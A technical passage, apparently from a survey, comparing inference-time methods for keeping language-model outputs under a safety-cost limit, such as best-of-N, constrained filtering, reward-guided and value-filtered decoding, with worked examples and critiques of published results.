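The risky method scores 0.06 higher than careful advice. This small lead has little effect in the tilted distribution, where careful advice remains more common because the reference model writes it twice as often. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring draft however small its lead, so it returns the risky method whenever at least one draft recommends it. This happens 59% of the time with 4 drafts and 99% of the time with 20, giving average costs of 0.75 and 1.97. As N grows further, the average cost approaches 2, the cost of the risky method (response 3), even though the multiplier was meant to hold the average at 0.

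Changing λ does not fix this. With a very large N, best-of-N returns the risky method for any λ between 0.25 and 0.667, and careful advice for any λ between 0.667 and 2. Its average cost jumps from 2 to −1 without passing through 0. Even without the KL penalty, the best policy with an average cost of 0 gives careful advice two times in three and the risky method otherwise. A rule that always picks the top score can mix answers in this way only if N is small enough that the available drafts vary by chance.

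The general relationship is now well understood. Suppose scores vary continuously and F(s) is the share of the reference model's responses that score below s. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response by N · F(s)^(N−1), because the other N − 1 drafts must all score lower. The tilted distribution multiplies it by a constant times exp(s / β). For the two to agree, F must be an exponential curve that rises to 1 at some maximum score b:

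F(s) = exp((s − b) / (β(N − 1))) for s ≤ b

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that this condition is necessary and sufficient. There is no reason to expect real scores to follow that curve, and exact agreement is impossible when the set of responses is finite, as it is for a language model with a length limit.

They also prove that if each token depends only on a fixed window of earlier ones and the score is a sum of local terms, the KL divergence per token between the two distributions goes to zero as responses get longer. This seems to favour best-of-N, but it requires N to grow exponentially with length. At a KL budget of 0.1 per token, a 200-token answer would take e^20 drafts, or about 485 million. The total divergence over a response can also be large even when the divergence per token approaches zero.

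Training has a similar weakness. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that methods that compute λ only once, as Huang and colleagues do, are not optimal when a real language model has to represent the policy. In both cases, λ is correct for an ideal policy, but the system runs an approximation of that policy.

### Soft best-of-N

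Soft best-of-N changes only the last step of best-of-N and comes much closer to the ideal. It draws N drafts and scores them as before, but picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(s / β), so a draft with a slightly higher score is only slightly more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes how this becomes ordinary best-of-N as β approaches zero and ordinary sampling from the reference model as β grows. For any fixed β, increasing N brings soft best-of-N closer to the tilted distribution.

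*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives the rate. Write q_λ for the tilted distribution and q_N for the distribution of soft best-of-N with the same score. Then

KL(q_λ ‖ q_N) ≤ log(1 + V / N)

where V is the variance of exp(s / β) over the reference model's responses, divided by the square of its mean. In the wasp-nest example V is about 0.28, so 20 drafts bring the divergence below 0.015. The average cost at λ = 0.647 is then within 0.01 of zero, compared with 1.97 for ordinary best-of-20.

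Convergence is slower when β is small. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the divergence by sinh²(1 / (2β)) / N. With β = 1 and N = 20 drafts, the bound is about 0.014. With β = 0.1 it is about 275, which is too large to guarantee anything. A tilt that steep concentrates on rare responses, which 20 drafts will usually miss.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that, at any N, soft best-of-N has a KL divergence from the reference model no larger than that of the tilted distribution. By this measure, using too few drafts does not make soft best-of-N overshoot. β does not limit the divergence of ordinary best-of-N in this way. In the wasp nest example, the tilted distribution at λ = 0.647 has a divergence of 0.16 from the reference model, while ordinary best-of-20 has a divergence of 1.54.

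### Why LARA's measured costs stay under the limit

Given all this, best-of-20 might be expected to miss its cost limits badly. It doesn't. Chittepu and colleagues recalibrated λ for a series of limits on Llama-3.2-3B and measured the average cost of best-of-20 each time:

| Limit d | Calibrated λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
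| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | – |

The measured cost is under the limit in every row that has a λ, usually by about 0.13. As the limit nears the lowest cost that search can reach, λ rises sharply, and at λ = 17.4 the reward hardly matters. No value of λ meets the limit of −5. Calibration used 20 drafts per prompt, so the safest of 20 drafts has an average cost above −5. A larger pool might contain safer drafts.

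The team also plotted helpfulness and cost against λ for both 3-billion-parameter models and for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. They describe the calibrated λ as the point below which best-of-N breaks the limit. For Llama-3.2-3B, the calibrated λ appears from the table to be somewhat higher than that point. Interpolating between the rows for −3.75 and −4.00 shows the measured cost crossing −4 at a λ of roughly 0.42, below the calibrated value of 0.61. Using the 97.5th percentile should produce a gap in this direction.

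The calibration procedure probably explains the close tracking. Step 2 weights each prompt's 20 drafts by exp((r − λc) / β) and averages their costs. That average is the expected cost of soft best-of-20 on those drafts. So the procedure tunes λ for soft best-of-20 rather than for the tilted distribution, and the experiment then runs ordinary best-of-20. When β is small compared with the gaps between scores, the soft and ordinary versions nearly always pick the same draft. The paper doesn't give the β used in calibration, so the size of the remaining difference is unknown.

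Averaging over many prompts also helps. On a single prompt, the cost of the selected draft jumps as λ passes certain values. Across thousands of prompts, the jumps occur at different values of λ, so the average cost falls almost smoothly as λ increases. The wasp nest example is a harsh test because it is a single prompt with two nearly tied answers. It disproves the general claim about best-of-N, but it doesn't show how far a typical system will miss.

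Chittepu and colleagues advise using an N at least as large as the number of drafts per prompt in calibration, because a smaller N would make λ too aggressive. But a larger N can raise the average cost. In the wasp nest example, the average cost of best-of-N at a fixed λ rises from 0 with two drafts to nearly 2 with twenty. The measured costs support the method at N = 20, and a developer who changes N, the sampling temperature or the mix of prompts should calibrate again.

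Calibrating ordinary best-of-N directly would be simpler. Suppose it picks draft A at one value of λ and draft B from the same set at a higher value. A beat B at the lower λ and B beat A at the higher one, and adding the two inequalities shows that B's cost cannot exceed A's. The average cost of best-of-N therefore never rises with λ, so binary search works without β or the tilted distribution. In the wasp nest example with a large N, the search would settle just above λ = 0.667, where best-of-N would always return careful advice, with a cost of −1 and a reward of 3.

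That outcome depends on the rewards in the example. For any finite λ, a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of harm. At λ = 0.667, the reckless method would win if the reward model scored it above 7.67 instead of 6, even though its cost is far over the limit.

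## Filtering by cost before ranking by reward

Constrained best-of-N stops a high reward from outweighing harm by applying the cost limit first and comparing rewards only afterwards:

1. Draw N complete responses from the reference model.
2. Score each with the cost model and discard every response whose cost is above d.
3. Return the remaining response with the highest reward.
4. If nothing remains, abstain.

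*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines the procedure this way, except that its safety model scores responses from 0 to 1 and a response needs a minimum score to pass. Because no response above the limit reaches step 3, the procedure meets the almost-sure constraint on modelled cost for any N.

*LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google dialogue model, with up to 137 billion parameters, that used this method before it had its current name. The system dropped candidate replies whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by a weighted sum of quality ratings, in which being sensible counted three times as much as being specific or interesting. The dialogue model predicted these ratings itself, so scoring a reply took only a few extra tokens.

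### How many drafts it takes

Suppose a share q of the reference model's responses to a prompt pass the filter. One draft fails with probability 1 − q, and N independent drafts all fail with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

To raise this chance to at least 1 − δ, the developer needs N ≥ log δ / log(1 − q).

| Pass rate q | Drafts for a 95% chance | Drafts for a 99% chance |
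|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (wasp nest, d = 0) | 3 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.02 | 149 | 228 |

For small q, a 95% chance of at least one passing draft takes about 3/q drafts, but a draft that passes may still be unhelpful. On the wasp-nest prompt, three drafts are enough for a 95% chance of a passing answer, while the same chance of getting the careful advice takes six.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and an average pass rate can be misleading. If half of all prompts have q = 0.6 and the other half have q = 0, the average is 0.3, but no number of drafts will produce a passing response on more than half of them. Data from Wachi and colleagues show a milder version. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and used ShieldGemma, a small safety classifier from Google, as the filter. With one draft per prompt,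 the system abstained 14.24% of the time. If every prompt had the same pass rate, four drafts would have cut this to 0.04%, but even with 256 drafts the system abstained on 1.26% of prompts, or nine of the 714.

The formula also assumes independent drafts, and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that a language model's outputs are not always independent. Drafts that share an opening, for example, tend to pass or fail together. The paper proposes estimating how many attempts it takes to get an unsafe response to each prompt, and treating a low number as a sign that the prompt needs stronger checks.

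### When nothing passes

Instead of abstaining or returning the least harmful draft, the program can keep sampling. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2024) regenerate each output until enough of a group of language models vote to approve it. In their model of the system, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises, if the developer chooses the number of voters and the approval threshold well. Sampling until the first pass takes 1/q drafts on average, or 50 at q = 0.02. At q = 0 it never ends, so a real system needs a cap.

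*LATTS* (2025), a paper on step-by-step reasoning, compares four actions to take when the cap is reached: stop with a default answer, continue from the best rejected step, go back one step, or start again. Continuing from the best rejected step is reasonable in mathematics, where a doubtful step may still lead to the right answer, but in a safety filter it would mean returning text that has just failed the test.

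Another option is to raise q. When a partial response fails its safety check, *SafeSpec* (2026) goes back to an earlier point, adds a prompt telling the model to consider safety, and samples several continuations from there. The added prompt changes the distribution of the drafts, so this can help when repeating the original request would keep failing.

### Good responses that fail the test

*SafeSpec* resamples partly because safety scores are noisy, so a rigid threshold causes needless refusals. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used one such threshold during training. A response normally received its helpfulness score, but if its safety score was below 0.15, it received the safety score instead. Meta reported a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for this threshold. If these figures describe the detection of unsafe responses, as the wording suggests, 11% of the flagged responses were safe,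 and 45% of the unsafe ones were not flagged.

Some cost models are much more cautious. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a test on 1,000 labelled responses from the Safe RLHF data. The Safe RLHF cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also rejected 422 of the 466 safe ones. A classifier that the team trained on the same data rejected only 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones. The Safe RLHF model's 58% accuracy on this test is surprising, because Dai and colleagues reported 85 to 96% for their own cost models. A difference in text format or threshold might explain part of the gap.

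An overcautious filter needs many more drafts. If 70% of drafts are safe, a filter that rejects safe responses at the first rate has a q of about 0.066 and needs 44 drafts for a 95% chance that at least one passes, compared with three drafts at the second rate.

Even 44 may be too few, because wrong rejections tend to cluster by topic. In an example from the same paper, a novelist asks how a character could pick a basic lock. The response recommends calling a locksmith, but the Safe RLHF cost model still rates it unsafe, which the team attributes to sensitivity to keywords. If words like "lockpick" trigger the rejection, most new drafts on the topic will be rejected too.

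Wachi and colleagues study a related sampler that also chooses among passing responses, and they bound the helpfulness it loses by wrongly rejecting responses. The bound is proportional to e / (1 − b), where e is the root-mean-square error of the safety score and b is the minimum score needed to pass. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the bound ten times larger. The bound does not depend on N, so drawing more drafts does not reduce it. It is not very informative at strict thresholds. For example, it exceeds the largest possible reward when e = 0.1 and b = 0.95.

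### Filter, linear price and excess penalty

Suppose a developer sets a high multiplier, λ = 3, as a precaution. The table compares three selection rules on the wasp-nest prompt with d = 0, assuming the drafts include all four responses.

| Response | Reward r | Cost c | Filter | Linear price, r − 3c | Excess penalty, r − 3 max(0, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal | 1 | −2 | Passes | **7** | 1 |
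| 2. Careful advice | 3 | −1 | **Passes, highest reward** | 6 | **3** |
| 3. Risky method | 5 | +2 | Discarded | −1 | −1 |
| 4. Reckless method | 6 | +6 | Discarded | −12 | −12 |

The filter returns the careful advice. The linear penalty returns the refusal because it adds three points to a response's score for each point of cost below the limit, although the constraint doesn't require this extra safety. A λ between 0.667 and 2 selects the careful advice here, but that range would be different for another prompt. A single λ, such as the one Chittepu and colleagues calibrate to a limit on average cost, will therefore be too low for some prompts and too high for others.

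The excess penalty charges only for cost above the limit:

r − λ max(0, c − d)

The excess penalty selects the careful advice for any λ above 1. As λ grows, it approaches a ranking rule from general constrained optimization, which *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) uses. That rule ranks all safe candidates above unsafe ones, then orders the safe ones by the objective and the unsafe ones by the size of their violation. With a very large λ, the excess penalty is therefore a filter that falls back on the lowest-cost draft when none passes. With a moderate λ, a draft with a slight violation can still win. For example, a draft with a reward of 5 and a cost of 0.1 scores 4.7 at λ = 3 and beats the careful advice.

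The wasp-nest example is favourable to the filter because its costs are assumed to be exact. If σ(c) is the probability that a response is unsafe, as in the Safe RLHF labelling scheme, a draft with a cost of −0.1 has a 48% chance of being unsafe and one with a cost of −3 has a 5% chance. A filter at d = 0 passes both, and the excess penalty is zero for both, but the linear penalty gives the safer one an advantage. A developer can add a margin to the filter by lowering d, but more drafts then fail, and at d = −1.5 only the refusal would pass.

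The filter also depends on the cost model's zero point, which comparisons alone do not determine. Adding 5 to all four wasp-nest costs would not change which draft has the highest r − λc, but a filter at d = 0 would then reject every answer, including the refusal.

### The excess penalty in Certifiable Safe RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, from October 2025, uses the excess penalty to fine-tune a language model and then again to choose among its drafts. In training, the penalty applies to the average cost, as λ max(0, E[c] − d). A decoder scores drafts one at a time and has no direct way to compute the average cost of the policy that results from its own choices. The team therefore applies the penalty to each draft. The average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average (Jensen's inequality), and max(0, ·) is convex, so

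E[max(0, c − d)] ≥ max(0, E[c] − d)

The decoding penalty is therefore at least as strict as the training penalty, and it rules out the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described.

The paper also claims that if at least one draft is within the limit and λ ≥ R/ε, where R is the largest absolute reward, the selected draft will cost at most d + ε. It argues that a draft over the limit by more than ε scores below R − λε, which is at most 0, while a safe draft scores its own reward. This works only if the safe draft's reward is not negative, but the paper allows rewards from −R to R. For example, if R = 5, ε = 1 and λ = 5, a safe draft with a reward of −5 loses to a draft that has a reward of 5 and exceeds the limit by 1.5, which scores −2.5. Requiring λ ≥ 2R/ε repairs the proof. A plain filter keeps the cost at or below d without any λ.

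The team trained the cost model by fine-tuning the last six layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons between responses. Annotators marked a response unsafe if it contained information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's intent. The team argues that comparisons can raise a safe response's cost score above zero because another response is safer, and gives a five-response example. But the example holds the safer response's score fixed. If that score can fall, training can satisfy both the comparisons and the labels.

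To test selection at generation time, the team took 80 random prompts from its dataset, which mixes ordinary requests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each prompt, it sampled ten responses from its own fine-tuned model and ten from the Safe RLHF model, then used the excess penalty to select one from each set. A human expert judged the selected responses. In a separate experiment, human evaluators judged single responses, generated without search, to random prompts from the same dataset.

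| Fine-tuned model | Safe, single response | Safe, best of 10 | Safe and helpful, single response | Safe and helpful, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 61% (49 of 80) | 59.2% | 55% (44 of 80) |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | 93.6% | 95% (76 of 80) | 90.3% | 91% (73 of 80) |

The gap between the two models in best-of-10 is far too large to be chance, but most of it comes from fine-tuning with the new cost model and training objective. Before any search, changing only the objective raised the share of safe single responses from 64.0% to 70.3%, changing only the cost model raised it to 75.3%, and changing both raised it to 93.6%. Selection appears to add about one percentage point to the new model's share of safe responses and nothing to the old one's, and with 80 prompts neither change is distinguishable from zero.

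If every draft had a 64% chance of being safe, regardless of the prompt, the sample-count formula gives a 99.996% chance that ten drafts would include at least one safe one. Yet in the Safe RLHF result, 39% of the selected responses were unsafe. Either the unsafe drafts were concentrated on certain prompts, or selection often picked an unsafe draft when a safe one was available. Counting the safe drafts for each prompt would show which explanation is correct.

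## Guiding generation token by token

Choosing among finished drafts requires generating many of them when most drafts for a prompt are unsafe. A decoder can instead raise the probability of some next tokens and lower that of others while the language model is generating a response. If the response would become unsafe at its twentieth word, the decoder can change that word and keep the first nineteen. This requires evaluating the response before it is finished.

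### The value of a prefix

Suppose the reference model has written "Pour petrol into the nest". It would go on to a warning (cost −2) 30% of the time and to instructions (cost 6) the other 70%, so the average final cost is 3.6. This average is the value of the prefix, and a value function assigns one to every prefix:

V_s(prefix) = E[s(x, y) | y begins with the prefix]

Here s can be the reward, the cost or a combination, and the reference model writes the rest of y.

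Sampling from the tilted distribution one token at a time requires a closely related average. As Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, explain, the exact probability of the next token z is

q*(z | prefix) ∝ p(z | prefix) · E[exp(s(x, y) / β) | y begins with the prefix and z]

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so a program divides the right-hand side by its sum over all tokens. A program can compute that sum, but the average covers every possible ending, and no program can list them all. Chittepu and colleagues give this as the reason their calibrated λ is only a heuristic in token-level decoders. Every method below estimates the average instead.

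### ARGS and the scoring of prefixes

The quickest estimate is to give the unfinished text to the ordinary reward model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, did this at every step:

1. Take the k tokens that the reference model considers most likely.
2. Append each one to the prefix and score the result with the reward model.
3. Add the log-probability of the token to w times this score, where w is a fixed weight.
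4. Pick the token with the highest total, or sample with probabilities that grow exponentially with the total.

ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with unguided greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated its answers as better or equal 64.33% of the time. The greedy version of ARGS is still a common baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs it with k = 25 and w between 0.5 and 1.

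Step 2 is the weak point. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained on complete responses may give any score to a prefix, because the training objective contains only the scores of complete responses. In their extreme example, the reward model gives zero to all unfinished text and the correct score to the finished response. It fits the training data perfectly, but a decoder that relies on it gets no guidance until the last token.

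The same argument applies to a cost model, where the problem is more serious. The safety labels of Dai and colleagues set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe only for complete responses. A prefix with a cost of −1 may still lead to a harmful response, so comparing its cost with the limit d has no clear meaning.

Rashid and colleagues also trained a reward model on prefixes. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length and labelled the start of the preferred response as preferred. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores determines the probability that the first prefix belongs to the better response. The prefix score resembles a value function, except that the endings come from the comparison data and not from the reference model. The resulting decoder, PARGS, has a next-token rule that matches a ratio of two tilted distributions for different lengths,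 so it doesn't reproduce the tilted distribution over complete responses either.

The table gives average rewards over 100 prompts per task. The summaries came from GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, and the other answers from 7-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
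| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

ARGS beat ordinary sampling on every task, so what real reward models learn from complete responses does help them somewhat in scoring prefixes. The problem is milder in practice than the theorem allows. Training on prefixes helped most with summaries. In dialogue, the gap between ARGS and PARGS was smaller than the standard error of about 0.2. Best-of-10, which scores only complete responses, was far ahead on the two tasks with larger models.

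### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a separate network to estimate the value function without changing the language model. One of their training methods samples complete responses from the reference model and trains the network to predict the final reward from every prefix. The other, CD-Q, trains the network so that its estimate for a prefix matches the average of its estimates one token later, and the true reward at the end. InferenceGuard, the system that Ji and colleagues built for almost-sure safety, also uses a learned value function, called a critic.

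The token-level form of controlled decoding samples the next token from

q(z | prefix) ∝ p(z | prefix) · exp(V(prefix, z) / β)

This distribution maximizes the expected final reward minus β times the KL divergence at the current token, assuming the reference model writes everything after it. It uses the exponential of an average, whereas the exact formula above uses the average of exponentials. Suppose every ending after token A scores 1, while half the endings after token B score 3 and half score −1. Both tokens have a value of 1, so controlled decoding gives them equal weight. With β = 1, the exact formula gives B about 3.8 times the weight of A, because decoding can still steer towards the good endings later.

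Plain averages do have a practical advantage when there are two scorers. The average of r − λc is the average of r minus λ times the average of c, so

V_{r − λc}(prefix) = V_r(prefix) − λV_c(prefix)

A developer can therefore train one value function for reward and one for cost, then change λ without retraining either. Mudgal and colleagues similarly combined a preference score with a length penalty. The penalty stopped the answers from growing longer but reduced the improvement in their quality.

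The blockwise form works with short passages. The program samples K continuations of M tokens each from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest value:

next block = the block among z₁, …, z_K with the largest V(prefix, block)

The program repeats this until a selected block ends the response. If the block length M covers the whole response, this is best-of-K. With shorter blocks, the program selects many times per response, so even a small K has a strong effect. The KL divergence from the reference model is at most log K − (K − 1)/K for each block. For K = 6, this limit is 0.96 per block, or 6.7 for a 200-token answer generated in blocks of 32 tokens.

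Mudgal and colleagues tested token-level and blockwise guidance on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. When the reward was the length of the answer, blockwise decoding with K = 6 did as well as best-of-50. When the reward was a learned score for helpfulness and harmlessness, token-level guidance helped little. Blockwise guidance helped substantially but did not match best-of-K, and larger blocks gave a better trade-off than smaller ones.

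The quality of the value estimates probably explains the difference. Preferences are harder to predict than length. Even on complete responses, the value networks agreed with human preferences only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they learned from. With longer blocks, the decoder uses the value networks less often and gives them more text to score.

### SITAlign: a threshold at every token

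Controlled decoding has no limit on cost. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) adds one in a method called SITAlign. It borrows the idea of "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people often pursue one main goal and only require the others to be good enough. In the terms used here, SITAlign chooses a distribution π for the next token so as to

maximize E[V_r(prefix, z)] − β · KL(π ‖ p), subject to E[V_c(prefix, z)] ≤ d

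where both averages run over tokens z drawn from π. The original states the constraint as a minimum harmlessness score, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed, and it allows several constraints at once.

The solution has the familiar tilted form, now for a single token:

π(z | prefix) ∝ p(z | prefix) · exp((V_r(prefix, z) − λV_c(prefix, z)) / β)

The multiplier λ is specific to this prefix, so the decoder needs a new one at every token. The exact λ minimizes β log Z_λ + λd, as in calibration for whole responses, except that Z_λ is now a sum over next tokens. Minimizing this function iteratively at every token would be too slow, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation around λ = 0, whose minimum has a direct formula.

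The published formula appears to contain a mistake. A quadratic approximation of β log Z_λ gives

λ ≈ β · (average V_c − d) / (variance of V_c)

or zero if the average is already within the limit. Both statistics refer to the distribution tilted by reward alone. The published derivation drops the logarithm and approximates Z_λ itself, which puts the mean square of the scores where the variance should be. The two are very different when scores lie far from zero, and SITAlign's harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0.

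If two equally likely tokens have equal rewards and expected costs of 12 and 16, with a limit of 13 and β = 1, the exact multiplier λ is 0.27. The variance formula gives 0.25, which lowers the average cost from 14 to 13.08. Using the mean square instead gives 0.005, which lowers it only to 13.98. If the code follows the published formula, the constraint has almost no effect in such cases.

SITAlign estimates the values with rollouts, meaning sampled completions. For each of ten candidate tokens, a second language model finishes the response, and the reward and harmlessness models score the result. A 200-token answer therefore takes at least 2,000 completions. The second model should already be tuned for the score being estimated. If it was tuned for a different one, the method reweights its completions. SITAlign does no fine-tuning itself, but it relies on a model that someone else has fine-tuned.

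Two theorems bound how far SITAlign falls short of the ideal, measured by the Lagrangian. The first assumes perfect multipliers. The shortfall is then at most

α · KL(ideal policy ‖ reference model) − β · h

where α is the penalty used in tuning the second model, and h adds up SITAlign's own KL divergence from its baseline over all tokens. The second covers the approximate multipliers, and its bound is

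Λ · (βL + largest threshold)

where Λ is the largest possible size of the multipliers and L is a constant that depends on the smoothness of Z_λ. The proof simply assumes that the error in the multipliers could be as large as Λ, so a better approximation would not improve the bound. Neither theorem limits how far the cost can exceed d, since a high reward can make up for a violation in the Lagrangian.

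### How SITAlign's compliance was measured

The main experiment used Zephyr-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, and the win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the method's answer at least as good. For helpfulness, SITAlign's win-tie rate was 22.3% higher than that of multi-objective decoding, which maximizes a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness.

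The researchers set the harmlessness threshold at −12 because, in a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses with at least that score to be harmless. They counted the constraint as met when SITAlign's win-tie rate for harmlessness against the baseline was 50%, and did not report how many of its responses reached −12. At that rate, up to half of SITAlign's answers could have been more harmful than the baseline's, and the win-tie rate does not measure how many answers were harmful.

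In the same experiment, SITAlign was more helpful than multi-objective decoding but had a lower harmlessness rate. Multi-objective decoding might have achieved the same trade-off with a different weight. A fair comparison would have matched the two methods on harmlessness before comparing their helpfulness.

### Why a limit at every token is not a limit on the response

Better multipliers and a better test would not fully fix SITAlign, because its constraint is an average over possible next tokens. Suppose a response has two words and the cost limit is d = 0. The first word is "Call" or "Pour", and "Call" always leads to a response with cost −2. After "Pour", the policy writes "water" (cost −2) three times in four and "petrol" (cost 6) one time in four.

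The value of "Pour" is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 = 0. A policy that always starts with "Pour" therefore has an expected cost of 0 at both the first and second words, which is within the limit. It satisfies the constraint at every step even though a quarter of its responses are "Pour petrol".

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that if such a constraint holds after every prefix, the finished responses meet the expected-cost constraint for each prompt. They do not necessarily meet a chance constraint or an almost-sure one.

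### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues replace the average with a test that each token must pass. Let V be the probability that a response will end up safe if the reference model continues it, and let τ be a threshold between 0 and 1. Then

π(z | prefix) = p(z | prefix) / Z if V(prefix, z) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. In the two-word example, "petrol" makes a safe ending impossible, so the filter removes it. The surviving tokens keep their original proportions. There is no reward model, and the aim is to make responses safe while changing as few of them as possible.

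Their first theorem states that, for every prompt, the filtered policy is at least as likely as the reference model to give a safe response. From any prefix it reaches, its chance of a safe ending is also at least τ. If V were exact, every response would be safe. After the last token, V is either 1 or 0, so any positive threshold removes every unsafe ending. Once the filter has accepted a prefix, it also always has an allowed next token, because the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, and at least one token must reach that average. In practice, failures come from errors in the estimate of V and from shortcuts in the program.

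A second theorem covers false interventions, in which the filter disturbs a response that would have been safe anyway. If the reference model answers a prompt safely with probability p₀, the chance that V drops below τ at any point in a response that ends safely is at most

[τ / (1 − τ)] · [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending as the text grows. Among responses that end safely, these odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by k is at most 1/k. With p₀ = 0.9, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must rise more than ninefold for V to fall below 0.5, which happens in at most 11% of safe responses. With p₀ = 0.3, the bound at τ = 0.5 exceeds 1 and gives no information.

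The bound assumes an exact V. When V is estimated, Einbinder and colleagues choose τ by conformal calibration on safe responses. This keeps the false-intervention rate, the share of safe responses the filter interrupts, at or below a target α, however poor the estimate. The guarantee does not limit how many unsafe responses pass, since a bad estimate leads to a low threshold that lets nearly everything through.

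### Robustness to errors in the value

A filter has some natural resistance to errors, because a mistake matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. In an exponential tilt, every error changes the probabilities. Einbinder and colleagues compare the two at a single token under a deliberately hostile error, which moves every value towards τ by an amount η. The expected true value under the filter then exceeds that under the tilt by at least

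2η · (1 − M − P)

where M is the probability that the filter picks a token whose true value is below τ, and P is the probability that the tilt picks one whose true value is above τ. The filter is certain to do better when M + P < 1. This usually holds if few tokens have values near the threshold.

The comparison doesn't isolate robustness, though. The theorem's tilt is constrained per token and tuned so that its estimated value averages exactly τ, whereas the filter requires every token to reach τ. This stricter rule would make the filter do better even without errors.

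### What the filter did in experiments

The experiments used three language models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The value estimator is a small network that reads the language model's internal state. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 responses each, and Llama-3.1-8B labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. The program draws up to 40 candidates for each token and accepts the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimated value.

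On HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, 84% of the unfiltered responses were harmless. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers allowed more false interventions.

| Target α | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the unfiltered response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
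| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

At the strictest target, the filter did not measurably improve safety. Reaching 93.5% harmlessness required letting it disturb almost half of the safe responses. On BeaverTails, harmlessness similarly rose from 86% before filtering to 90% at α = 0.45 and 95% at α = 0.85. Part of the fall in helpfulness is unavoidable, because the judge counted any refusal of a harmful request as unhelpful.

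The filter kept answers closer to the originals than ARGS, controlled decoding and a rejection-sampling method did. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as theirs or somewhat better, with no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. All the methods used the same value estimates, so the comparison covers only their decoding rules.

Einbinder and colleagues then added random noise to the estimates. The filter was safer than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 settings. But they ran controlled decoding so weakly that the largest possible difference in value changes the odds between two tokens by only 22%. Without noise, this raised harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF from 76% to just 79.5%, compared with 93.5% for the filter. The result shows that the filter tolerates noise well, but not how well a stronger tilt would tolerate it.

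The harmlessness figures also have a weakness, because the same model labelled the training data and graded the final answers. Errors it made in both roles would not show up in the table. The researchers checked 280 of its judgments and agreed with 91.4% of them.

The filter can also make a response worse. When prompted for how to make a pipe for smoking crack, the unfiltered model discouraged the idea. At α = 0.05, the filter replaced a few words, and the resulting answer condemned drug use but then began to describe how people build such a pipe. A token that looks safer by itself can lead to an ending that the estimator did not predict.

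### Small errors over many tokens

A decoder that makes hundreds of decisions per response needs each one to be very reliable. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of letting through a fatal token, about 18% of 200-token responses will contain at least one.

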